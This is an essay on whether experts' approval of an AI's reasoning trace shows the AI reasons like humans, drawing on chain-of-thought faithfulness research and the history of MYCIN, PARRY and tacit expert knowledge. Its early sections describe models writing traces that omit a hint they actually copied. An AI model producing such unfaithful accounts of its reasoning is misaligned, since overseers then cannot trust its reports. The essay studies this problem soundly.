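# Expert endorsement as evidence that an AI reasons the way humans do

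## What an expert's endorsement claims

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in the plane. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that "the model is reasoning like a human would."

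A statement like this is an endorsement, in which someone who knows a field reads the reasoning an AI system has written out and says that it matches how they or others in the field reason. Others then cite the endorsement as evidence of process alignment, the larger claim that the AI uses the same considerations and strategy as human experts to reach its answers, and does not merely give the same answers. Bubeck works for the company that built the model, which is a reason for some caution. But most of the difficulty in inferring process alignment from an endorsement would remain even if the expert had no stake.

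### What the expert reads

Language models produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. In 2022 researchers found that these models do better on simple logic and arithmetic problems if the prompt contains worked examples, or just the instruction to think step by step. The resulting intermediate text is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to calculate 25 + 144 = 169, which gives a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

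A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write this kind of text unprompted before it answers. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Each token goes back into the model as input for the next one, so the trace can help to produce the answer without describing how the answer came about. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the trace to words a person mumbles to jog their memory. Related words may help, but it barely matters what they are.

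Outside readers often see text that is one step further removed from the model's reasoning. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Quanta Magazine notes that for the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had made with Codex, another OpenAI model. Readers who found that summary human-like were therefore judging text that humans had helped write.

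### Four objects and one comparison

An endorsement involves four things that are easy to run together:

- the AI's underlying process, which is the computation that in fact produces the answer
- the AI's reasoning trace, raw or rewritten
- the expert's underlying process, which is the thinking that in fact produces the expert's answer
- the expert's self-account, which is how the expert describes that thinking

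Process alignment is a relation between the model's computation and the expert's thinking. The expert cannot observe the model's computation and has at best a partial view of their own thinking, but they can check whether the model's trace agrees with their account of how they think.

Inferring process alignment from that agreement requires three assumptions. The first is that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. The second is that the expert's account of their own reasoning is accurate. The third is that the expert would have noticed a mismatch. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold, as the triangle shows. Suppose a mathematics teacher reads the trace and says, "That's how I do it."

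- *The trace is unfaithful.* The prompt also contained the line "the answer is 30." The model took its answer from there, and the Pythagorean steps played no part. The teacher really does use the theorem, and read the trace with care.
- *The self-account is inaccurate.* The model computed just as it wrote. The teacher has set this exercise for twenty years, sees 5 and 12, and remembers 13. Asked for their method, they sincerely give the derivation they teach.
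- *The expert misses the mismatch.* The model computed as it wrote, and the teacher knows full well that they recall the 13 from memory. But they skim, see a familiar theorem and the right number, and nod.

In every one of these cases the endorsement is honest, and the teacher and the model work differently.

Errors can also cancel out. If the model had memorised the 13 as well, and then wrote out the textbook derivation as the teacher would, the endorsement would be true by luck. This is plausible because models learn from huge quantities of human-written solutions, and teachers learn to explain from the same kind of material. A model's trace and a teacher's self-account may therefore agree because both follow the conventions for writing up a solution, however each reached the answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems to the person who notices it.

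### Convincing text and accurate text

In their 2020 paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg separated two properties of an explanation that people tend to merge. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They warned researchers not to measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because people cannot see that process and can only report whether the explanation persuades them. An expert's endorsement is also a judgement of plausibility. It is a demanding test because experts are harder to persuade than most readers, but expertise in medicine or geometry does not let them see the model's computation.

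A trace can convince an expert without showing how the model reached its answer, and the reverse can also happen. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the triangle question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm." A model may copy the 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. A teacher would mistake this for an addition error. A trace full of broken phrases and stray foreign words, on the other hand, might convince no one even though it determined the answer.

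Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. They require the steps to be sound as well as causally relevant to the answer and complete in what they disclose. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to rely on a trace. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense works better for weighing an endorsement, because a trace can accurately record bad reasoning, and an expert's approval of the reasoning doesn't establish that the record is accurate.

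Researchers often overlook the distinction. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical papers in that set, 16 did so.

### How deep the match goes

"It reasons like an expert" also leaves open how much the model and the expert must have in common. Suppose a clinician and a model each predict whether a 72-year-old patient with an infection, a high temperature and a fast pulse will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the next twelve hours. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) uses sepsis prediction as one of seven tasks for testing whether a model's explanations match expert reasoning. The clinician and the model could match at four levels.

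An expert's endorsement can mean that the model and the clinician gave the same answer, such as "yes". A model that looked only at the patient's demeanour, which clinicians treat as a minor signal, could also give that answer.

*Considerations used.* Both rely on the same facts, here age, temperature and pulse.

An endorsement may claim that the model and the clinician share a *strategy*, meaning that they combine the facts in the same way. The clinician might check whether the patient shows at least two signs from a standard list for inflammation, ask whether the infection explains them, and then raise the estimate because of the patient's age. A model could instead add the same facts into one weighted score, with no order and no threshold. The two would agree about this patient but might well disagree about another who has a single, extreme sign.

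Nerve cells carry out each step of human reasoning, and matrix multiplication carries out each step of an AI's. The mechanisms therefore don't match, and nobody who endorses an AI's reasoning trace means to say that they do.

Process alignment is a match in considerations and strategy, so it matters which of these an expert had in mind when endorsing a model. Bubeck's stated reason for comparing the model with humans was that it did not use Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and that humans don't reason with Lean either. This reason concerns tools and is compatible with almost any set of considerations and almost any strategy.

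Havaldar and colleagues try to measure something they call expert alignment, which they distinguish from both plausibility and faithfulness. With ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology they drew up lists of the criteria that matter for each task. For sepsis, one criterion is age over 65. A language model then splits an explanation into single claims, discards those that are irrelevant or that the input does not support, groups the rest by criterion, and marks each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Each claim takes the best mark among its groups, and discarded or ungrouped claims get 0. With $a_i$ for the mark of claim $i$, the score of an explanation with $n$ claims is the plain average:

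$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

An explanation that cites the patient's age (1), the temperature (1), a vague remark about the pulse (0.5) and the patient's demeanour (0) would score 0.625.

This method is a tidy way to check considerations, and more explicit than an expert's overall impression. It reveals little about strategy, because the average is the same whatever order the claims come in. It also compares only texts, namely the model's explanation and a list that an AI literature search drafted and the experts corrected until they agreed on it. The list is in effect the experts' collective account of their own reasoning. Havaldar and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that the model "thinks like an expert," but that conclusion holds only if the explanation is faithful and the list accurately describes what clinicians do at the bedside.

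The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made an earlier version of this distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce that output by the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. A table that lists the hypotenuse for every pair of whole-number legs up to 100 is weakly equivalent, over that range, to a program that squares the legs, adds the squares and takes the square root, but the two are not strongly equivalent.

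An expert's endorsement usually covers too little to establish even weak equivalence, which concerns all inputs, because the expert has typically read only a handful of traces. Strong equivalence also needs other kinds of evidence, such as the response times that Pylyshyn discussed. If people slow down on certain problems, a strongly equivalent program should need more steps on those problems. His standard is roughly a match in strategy, except that the elementary steps must correspond too. It does not require the same physical material.

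### Why anyone wants the processes to match

The table has no entry for a triangle with legs of 20 and 101, and its perfect record up to 100 would not have warned a user who didn't know it was a table. The main practical reason to care about process is that someone who knows the procedure can predict what it will do on new cases, including where it will fail. A supervisor who can follow the strategy can also catch a mistake before it leads to a wrong answer. Sometimes nobody can check the answer, so confidence has to come from how the system reached it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that trust in these systems depends on getting "the right answer for the right reason."

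The AI safety company Conjecture made this its whole research programme. Its February 2023 proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, called for AI that would play chess well "for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The emulation was to be "logical" and not physical, so either a neural network or ordinary code could do the work, as long as the system followed the steps of human thought and no unaccounted-for computation took place beneath them. In the terms used above, the proposal required a match in strategy but not in mechanism. Conjecture expected that developers could then predict and limit what a system was able to do, and that its failures would by default be of a familiar human kind.

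Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) promised systems that show their reasoning in language people can read, so that users can correct it. Conjecture planned to assemble these systems from components and use language models sparingly. It held that large language models use logic "entirely different from how humans think." It therefore proposed to design the systems to reason as humans do, rather than train a large model and then ask experts whether the output looked right.

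A reader who replied to the February post doubted the premise that people know how to build safe systems out of human-level reasoners, and pointed to corporations racing each other to build AI. Conjecture had conceded in a footnote that humans are not inherently aligned, and based its case on people knowing roughly when human thinking goes wrong. That seems a fair but limited reply, because it makes process alignment an argument for predictability and only indirectly one for safety.

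The proposal was short-lived. Conjecture shared few technical details, and neither of the 2023 texts reports a test of whether a finished system reasoned as people do. By December 2024 the company's founders were calling their work "cognitive software," meaning programs for the kind of task one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern (Leahy and Alfour, 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*). In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who had led Conjecture as chief executive, announced that the company was closing down and moved to the nonprofit ControlAI.

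Many people think that whether an AI reasons the way humans do is a distraction and that only its results need checking. Bubeck leans this way despite the talk of human-like reasoning, saying, "It's more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do." Mitchell offers the best example for this view, AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins. Nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on, but they seem to work.

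For mathematics this position is very strong, because a checker such as Lean can check a proof's validity regardless of who or what found it. The position also applies more widely than its critics sometimes admit. A hospital can compare thousands of sepsis forecasts with what then happened to the patients, and learn the error rate without any theory of how the model works. But that error rate carries over only to patients who resemble the ones already counted. The method also needs an outcome that somebody can observe, and observing it must be quick and affordable enough to be useful. Much expert advice has no such outcome. A doctor who picks one treatment never sees how the same patient would have done on the other. In those cases people rely on evidence about how the advice was produced, and an expert's endorsement is often the easiest such evidence to get.

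## What expert approval showed about expert systems

Specialists who treat serious infections often can't tell from the outcome whether their advice was right, because a patient on the best available drug may die anyway and another may recover on the wrong one. Researchers at Stanford faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, and had to decide how to judge its performance. They chose agreement with specialists as the standard, "even if both MYCIN and the experts turned out to be wrong," as they wrote in *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited.

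MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge drawn from human experts. In 1984, Weiss and Kulikowski defined an expert system as "a computer model of expert human reasoning" that reaches the same conclusions as the expert. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) quote this definition in their survey *Expert system verification and validation*. Under this definition, an expert system must both reach the expert's conclusions and model the expert's reasoning. MYCIN's builders tested its conclusions carefully and got a good result, but that result gave them very little evidence about whether it reasoned like an expert.

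### From finding to conclusion

A rule-based system stores the expert's knowledge as if-then rules. *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques* (Heatherton and Vikan, 1990) describes three parts: a knowledge base that holds the rules and facts, an inference engine that applies them, and an interface through which the user answers questions and reads the advice. The inference engine can start from the known facts and draw whatever conclusions follow (forward chaining), or start from a possible conclusion and look for evidence (backward chaining). A doctor does something like forward chaining when a patient has only vague complaints, and something like backward chaining when an obvious symptom immediately suggests a diagnosis.

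MYCIN mostly worked backward, from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. One of its rules was that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

Suppose a laboratory has grown a bacterium from a patient's blood. MYCIN's goal is to identify it, so it collects the rules whose conclusions concern identity and comes to this one. It asks the physician for the dye result and the shape, and the physician enters "Gram-negative" and "rod" with full certainty. The physician is less sure that the organism is anaerobic and gives that a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN takes the weakest of the three conditions and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

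$$0.6 \times \min(1,\ 1,\ 0.8) = 0.48$$

If a second rule supports the same identity with strength 0.3, MYCIN adds 30% of the remaining doubt to the existing 0.48, which gives $0.48 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.48) = 0.636$. These numbers are called certainty factors and are not probabilities. Once MYCIN has a list of likely organisms, it chooses drugs that cover them and checks for problems such as allergies.

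A physician could interrupt MYCIN to ask why it needed a fact, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Those rules produced the answer, so MYCIN's explanations raise much less doubt about faithfulness than a language model's reasoning trace does. A misleading trace therefore can't explain a gap between MYCIN's reasoning and a physician's.

### The blinded test of MYCIN's advice

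The Stanford team's first two evaluations of MYCIN covered bacteria in the blood. In the first, five Stanford specialists read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for 15 cases. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, worked from patients' charts. Approval was about 75% both times. The team had hoped for 90%, but didn't know what score a human specialist would get. The evaluators knew they were judging a computer, and some clearly held that against it. One objected, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

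In the third evaluation, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the team hid who had written the advice. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, bacterial and viral disease, with at most three of them viral. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, and they could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription.

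Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw them in random order and a standard format, and did not know that a computer had written any of them. They wrote down their own recommendation for each case before they marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Counting the first two marks as approval gives these results:

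| Prescriber | Approving marks, out of 80 | Cases that most evaluators approved, out of 10 | Cases that left a treatable organism uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

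MYCIN came first, but only two marks ahead of the best faculty member. That lead is too small to mean much, especially since Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, later found 37 inconsistencies among the 800 marks. For example, an evaluator might reject a prescription identical to their own, or mark the same treatment differently for two prescribers. Some of these inconsistencies probably arose because evaluators considered the dose, although they were instructed to judge only the choice of drug.

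Letsinger also found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. The evaluators approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about half the time. When Letsinger scored the evaluators' own recommendations against one another's judgements, the evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them did better than MYCIN. MYCIN therefore seems to have prescribed about as well as a good specialist, in a field where good specialists often disagree.

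But the evaluators saw only lists of drugs, so MYCIN could do well without reasoning as they did. Its builders did not intend it to simulate human problem solving "in any formal way." Some of the reasons Yu and colleagues gave for its success are differences from human thinking. Doctors have a maxim that one has to think of a disease to recognise it. A rare disease stayed in MYCIN's memory once somebody had entered it, and the program went through the risk factors systematically every time.

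In another experiment, William Clancey, who co-wrote the meningitis evaluation, and a colleague named Cooper altered the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules over a wide range. The program's decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed. An evaluator who approved of one version would therefore have approved of most of the others too, so the 

advice was weak evidence of what was inside the program.

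### What the rules left out

Clancey also wanted to use MYCIN to teach, so he built GUIDON, a tutoring program that took medical students through cases with MYCIN's rules as the course material. If the rules contained what the experts knew, students who learned them should have diagnosed as experts do. In his 1983 paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey explained what was missing from the rules.

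One of his examples is a rule with five conditions, in this order: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, the rule gives some support to two particular bacteria. MYCIN checks the conditions one at a time and stops at the first that fails. The age condition mainly keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The others are ordered so that the program moves from a broad kind of disease to a narrower one, as a physician would.

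None of this is stated in the rule. A student sees five conditions joined by "and," with no sign that one prevents a silly question or that the sequence follows a plan. The medical reasons are missing too. Another rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but omitted the reason, which is that the drug damages developing teeth. The physicians' diagnostic strategy was present only in how the rule writers had arranged the rules, so the program could follow the strategy but could not explain it.

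If someone shuffled the five conditions, MYCIN would usually recommend the same drugs but ask some odd questions on the way. An evaluator who saw only the recommendation could not notice. The specialists in the first study, who read printouts of MYCIN's questions, complained that they could not get a feel for the patient from them and wondered how the program could. The new design hid who had written each recommendation, which removed the evaluators' prejudice against computers but also their only view of how MYCIN worked through a case.

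From 1981 on, Clancey and Letsinger responded with NEOMYCIN, which stored facts about diseases separately from the procedure for diagnosing them, a set of general rules that named no disease. Under one rule, when the candidate diseases belonged to different broad classes, the program looked for a question that would separate them. Other rules determined when it moved from a confirmed class to its subtypes. NEOMYCIN also reasoned forward from early findings. A headache and a stiff neck brought meningitis to the top of its list at once, as they would for a physician, and that hypothesis guided its next questions. MYCIN had instead worked through its goals in a fixed order.

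MYCIN's process was therefore only partly aligned with that of physicians. It used many of the considerations they use, because physicians had supplied them, but it did not share their strategy. A specialist in 1979 could honestly have approved its advice and every one of its rules, and still have been wrong to conclude that it diagnosed the way physicians did.

### Face validity

Psychologists who design tests had argued about this kind of approval long before. They say a test has face validity if it looks as though it measures what it should. In 1947 the psychometrician Charles Mosier complained that people used the term to mean quite different things. Some meant that the test's tasks are samples of the skill itself, as when a spelling test makes people spell. Others meant that the test looks sensible to the people taking it, which helps to win their cooperation. Mosier had no serious objection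 to either use, but he called it a fallacy to assume, without checking, that a test works because it looks relevant.

In 1985, Baruch Nevo tried to defend face validity by treating it as something to measure. Researchers could ask test takers or other lay users to rate how suitable a test seemed, and report the ratings alongside other evidence. On this view, face validity is useful information about how people receive a test, but it can't replace evidence that the test measures what it should.

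Builders of computer models adopted the term. In *Face Validation in Large-Scale Simulation Projects*, Öztürk describes face validation as experts judging whether a model and its results are reasonable, and notes that people favour it when data are scarce. In their 1987 article on validating expert systems, O'Keefe, Balci and Smith described it as a helpful preliminary to more formal tests. In practice, it was often the only validation done. In *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), Balci and Smith called most validation of the time ad hoc and informal, and in some cases "of dubious value." O'Keefe and O'Leary add that developers without test cases often relied entirely on whether the system seemed credible to the expert, the users and themselves.

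Expert review is useful as a preliminary check. A specialist can quickly see that a program has recommended a drug to which the patient is allergic, and nobody needs statistics to take that seriously. Users also ignore advice from a program whose reasoning seems absurd to them, even if the advice is good. And an expert's unease can suggest what to test next, as the complaints about MYCIN's questions might have done. In each case, the expert's objections are more informative than their approval, because one bad recommendation shows a fault, while output that looks fine doesn't show how the program produced it.

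How much evidence a model needs beyond face validity depends on what its builder claims. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, accepted in a 1973 draft of *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* that a rough approximation may be enough for a training device. A model offered as an explanation of a psychological process, as Colby's was, has to pass stricter tests.

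### PARRY and the psychiatrists

PARRY was a program that answered a psychiatrist's typed questions as a paranoid patient might. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. PARRY searched each question for patterns and classed them as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called anger, a threat raised one called fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences, based on the topic and the levels of the variables. If it found no pattern in the question, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or started a new one.

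Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Colby and Hilf then tried 100 members of a computing society, in case knowledge of computers would help. Sixty-seven replied and 32 (48%) were right, so both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing.

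Colby and Hilf called a simulation successful, at least to the degree that the test measured, if expert judges could not tell it from what it simulated. They also held that a description of a successful program's structure offers a theoretical explanation of the process it simulates. That inference fails, and Colby and Hilf themselves supplied the best evidence against it.

In the finished version of the multidimensional paper, Colby and Hilf (1973) report a second program, RANDOM-PARRY, which chose among PARRY's stock sentences at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and Colby and Hilf sent the transcripts, again paired with a patient's, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) picked out the patient. So a program with no working model of fear, anger or mistrust passed the test as well as PARRY, which embodied the theory. The psychiatrists'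 failure to spot PARRY therefore can't be evidence for the theory.

Choosing paranoia also made the program's failures to understand easier to excuse. When a patient changes the subject or answers a question with a question, a psychiatrist may well attribute it to the illness. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum mocked this sort of validation in a 1974 letter, claiming to have simulated autism with a program that never responded.

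The test was also statistically weak. With only 41 replies, the results were compatible with anything up to about 66% of all psychiatrists being able to tell PARRY from a patient. A larger sample might have revealed a real difference, and so might letting the judges conduct the interviews. Colby and Hilf conceded that their 1971 program would not have passed if judges had done so. Even a program that did pass would only have matched patients in what it typed. The count of right and wrong guesses would be the same whether the program worked the way patients do, the judges saw too little of either, or quite different processes happened to produce similar text.

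Colby and Hilf therefore asked experts for more detail. They had psychiatrists score the replies from 0 to 9 on twelve dimensions, and PARRY differed clearly from the patients on seven of them. It seemed angrier (2.96 against 2.03), more suspicious, more mistrustful and worse at understanding language, but less deluded (1.51 against 3.06). The ratings also separated PARRY from RANDOM-PARRY on thought disorder and bizarreness, but not significantly on understanding of language, even though RANDOM-PARRY ignored every question. The scores still covered only what PARRY typed, but its builders could use them to identify what to fix.

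### The case for asking experts anyway

It would be unfair to blame the builders of expert systems for relying on experts, since they often had no better standard and informal approval was easy to get. The MYCIN team improved their system this way in the early 1970s, running about a hundred cases and revising the rules whenever problems turned up. Formal reviews took more time and money. Some of the specialists in the second MYCIN study took over a year to return their forms, even though the team had paid them a small fee.

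Comparison with experts also exposed faults. O'Leary, in *Knowledge Acquisition Opportunities Resulting from Verification, Validation and Maintenance*, argues that each disagreement between a system and an expert points to knowledge that may be missing, wrong or inconsistent. In his example from the US tax authority, a newly hired clerical worker used an expert system to rerun cases that analysts had already finished. When the system's answer differed from the analyst's, she asked the analyst who was right and why. Sometimes the expert is at fault. O'Keefe and O'Leary mention a system for selecting staff that disagreed with past decisions because the expert had missed or misread something.

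They were stricter about approval from the expert whose knowledge had gone into the program. They wrote that this expert's sign-off was convenient if anyone worried about legal liability, but "whether it validates a system is very debatable." They preferred blinded comparison by outside experts, and counted the MYCIN evaluation as a Turing test of this kind, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge try to tell a machine from a person. This is a good way to judge the quality of advice because nobody has to know the right answer. O'Keefe and O'Leary also treated the line of reasoning as something to check, so that a system would make "the right decisions for the right reasons."

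Some designers tried to model their expert systems on the way human experts think. The psychologist Philip Slatter reviewed this approach in 1987 under the name "cognitive emulation," a phrase Conjecture used for its own proposal in 2023. He thought some emulation was unavoidable, because the knowledge came from people and people had to understand the result, but that copying human thought in full was neither realistic nor desirable. For instance, a program has no reason to copy an expert's poor memory.

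Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, was more doubtful, and argued that people and expert systems solve problems in such different ways that comparing them aspect by aspect "seems fruitless." That goes too far, because Clancey did compare MYCIN with physicians on one aspect, the order in which they pursue hypotheses, and learned from the comparison what to build next. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe other researchers who recorded experts at work and compared the shares of time that the experts and the system spent on activities such as conjecturing and questioning.

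Expert endorsement of a system like NEOMYCIN was better supported than endorsement of a language model is, because the designers had tried to build in the expert's strategy and anyone could check by reading the program's rules. An expert who approved of those rules was approving of what the program actually did. But the rules came from what physicians said and did in front of the designers, so they could match the physicians' thinking only as well as the designers had understood it.

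## Whether experts can say how they reason

To build most expert systems, a knowledge engineer, the person who would write the program, first questioned a specialist about one kind of case after another and turned the answers into rules. This took far longer than the builders had hoped. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, described this process as the field's bottleneck, and by 1983 the phrase was in the standard handbook.

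The rest of the work was easier. MYCIN's builders removed the medical rules and kept the inference engine as a "shell" that other people could fill with rules about other subjects. Experts could hardly ever state their knowledge in separate pieces that would each work as a rule alongside all the others, but the early tools for filling shells were built on the assumption that they could, as *Contemporary Knowledge Engineering and Cognition* (Schmalhofer, Strube and Wetter 1992) recounts.

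Some of the causes were mundane. In *Eliciting Knowledge and Transferring it Effectively to a Knowledge-Based System*, Gaines and Shaw quote the handbook's point that the engineer knows much less about the field than the expert, and that the words an expert uses with a novice are often inadequate for solving problems. Patience and study can fix this. But experts also often do not know the answers the engineer is looking for, and this is the problem that matters for an endorsement.

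### How practice hides a skill

Johnson, Johnson and Little (1984), in *Expertise in Trial Advocacy*, use a theory of skill from the psychologist Paul Fitts to explain why experts can struggle to say how they reason. A learner first works out, from instruction or trial and error, which actions suit which circumstances. Practice with feedback makes those actions smooth and accurate. With much more practice, the learner can perform them without thinking, but no longer has conscious access to the connections that produce them. Johnson and colleagues were writing about trial lawyers, and they concluded that this poses a problem for law schools, because those who teach a skill "have lost access to the basis for what they wish to teach."

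In 1982, the psychologist John Anderson proposed that a beginner stores what the teacher said as a statement and consults it at every step, which is slow and takes up attention. With practice, the beginner builds procedures that go straight from a situation to an action, and merges steps that always follow one another. Anderson called this knowledge compilation, by analogy with translating a program into a form that runs fast but that people can't easily read. This would explain how a mathematics teacher can recall the 13 in the triangle exercise without working it out and still recite the theorem.

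When asked how they reason, experts usually have an account ready, often the one they learned from or the one they teach.

Experts sometimes can't explain what they do when nobody ever gave them an account of it. Johnson and colleagues take an example from David Sudnow's book about learning jazz piano. Sudnow would stop his teacher to ask about something he had just played over the G minor chord, and the teacher had trouble identifying what Sudnow meant. The teacher would then play something that sounded like jazz and used the same notes, but it was not what he had played before. He could repeat a figure only if he had intended, while first playing it, to show it again.

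Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is that people can recognize one face among thousands but can't say how. This differs from Anderson's case, because the teacher once did the triangle step by step and could in principle remember doing so, whereas nobody learns to recognize faces from instructions. Taking experts back to their training may therefore help an interviewer recover knowledge like the teacher's, but not knowledge like face recognition.

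Paul Johnson, one of the three who wrote on trial lawyers, had called this problem the paradox of expertise in a 1983 paper, *What Kind of Expert Should a System Be?* As people become more skilled, they can describe less of their skill, so the knowledge a system's builder most wants is what the expert is least able to describe. Johnson also distinguished reconstructed reasoning, the orderly version that experts give to students and colleagues, from reasoning in use, which is whatever they do with a patient in front of them. He tells of a physician whose bedside practice did not match what he taught in class. When Johnson pointed this out, the physician cheerfully agreed. He said he did not know how he made diagnoses but had to teach something, so he made up plausible methods and hoped that students could turn them into effective ones.

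That physician was unusually frank, and a less frank one might have endorsed a program that diagnosed by his classroom method. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff says people in business have the same habit. He calls it "a courtesy unconnected with reality" to write up a decision as a neat series of logical steps.

### Skill and description in experiments

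Anecdotes like these don't establish how common the gap is. The best-known experiments on it used a simulated sugar factory. The player chooses how many workers to employ, sees how much sugar comes out, and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. With $W$ for the workforce in hundreds and $P$ for the output in thousands of tons, the factory follows this rule:

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$$

Both numbers run from 1 to 12, and on about two trials in three the computer also moves the output one step up or down at random. The task is hard because output depends on the previous output as well as on the workforce. Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the player hires 900 workers. Output jumps to 12,000 tons, and if the player leaves the workforce alone, it drops back to 6,000 and then rises to 12,000 again. Nine hundred is the right number only if the factory is already making 9,000 tons.

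Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments with tasks of this kind and gave people a written questionnaire afterwards. Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Spoken instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk as they worked. Talking without instruction improved neither. In the first experiment, the people who controlled the factory best tended to score worst on the questions.

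The last result made the work famous because it suggested that people learn in two separate ways, one of which they can't report. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered another explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. They pointed out that good players reach the target and stay near it, so they see far fewer of the factory's 144 combinations of output and workforce than bad players do. The questionnaire asked what would happen in combinations from across the whole range, which gave the bad players an advantage.

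To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students at the University of Bonn play two blocks of 30 trials. On average, the students were on target in 7.6 trials of the first block and about 9 of the second. They then answered 12 questions and got 5 right, compared with about 3 expected from guessing. As the explanation predicts, students who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly and controlled the factory less well, though this pattern held only under certain conditions. Berry was one of the three authors, so she was partly correcting her own earlier interpretation.

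A poor score on that questionnaire therefore doesn't prove that good players couldn't describe what they did. A fairer test is to have them explain it to somebody else, as William Stanley and colleagues did in 1989 when they asked players to write instructions for a partner who had never seen the task. The players' own scores rose well before their instructions were good enough to help anyone. In a review, Dienes and Berry (1997) cite this study and the 1984 one as evidence that people can learn to hold a system at a target without being able to tell others freely how to decide. That weaker claim seems safe, although players do eventually become able to describe what they do.

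An hour with a toy factory does not make anyone an expert. The closest thing to a test on real experts is a 2012 study by Richard Clark, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, and surgeons he worked with. In it, ten trauma surgeons described how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it without help left out nearly 70% of the decisions the procedure requires.

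In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan, Clark and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the windpipe for a patient who can't breathe. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps drawn from detailed interviews with surgeons.

| Kind of step | On the list | Left out of the lesson, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
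| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Surgeons described their actions most completely, perhaps because they can see what their hands are doing. They left out the most when describing their judgements, which are the part of reasoning that an expert assesses when endorsing an AI's reasoning.

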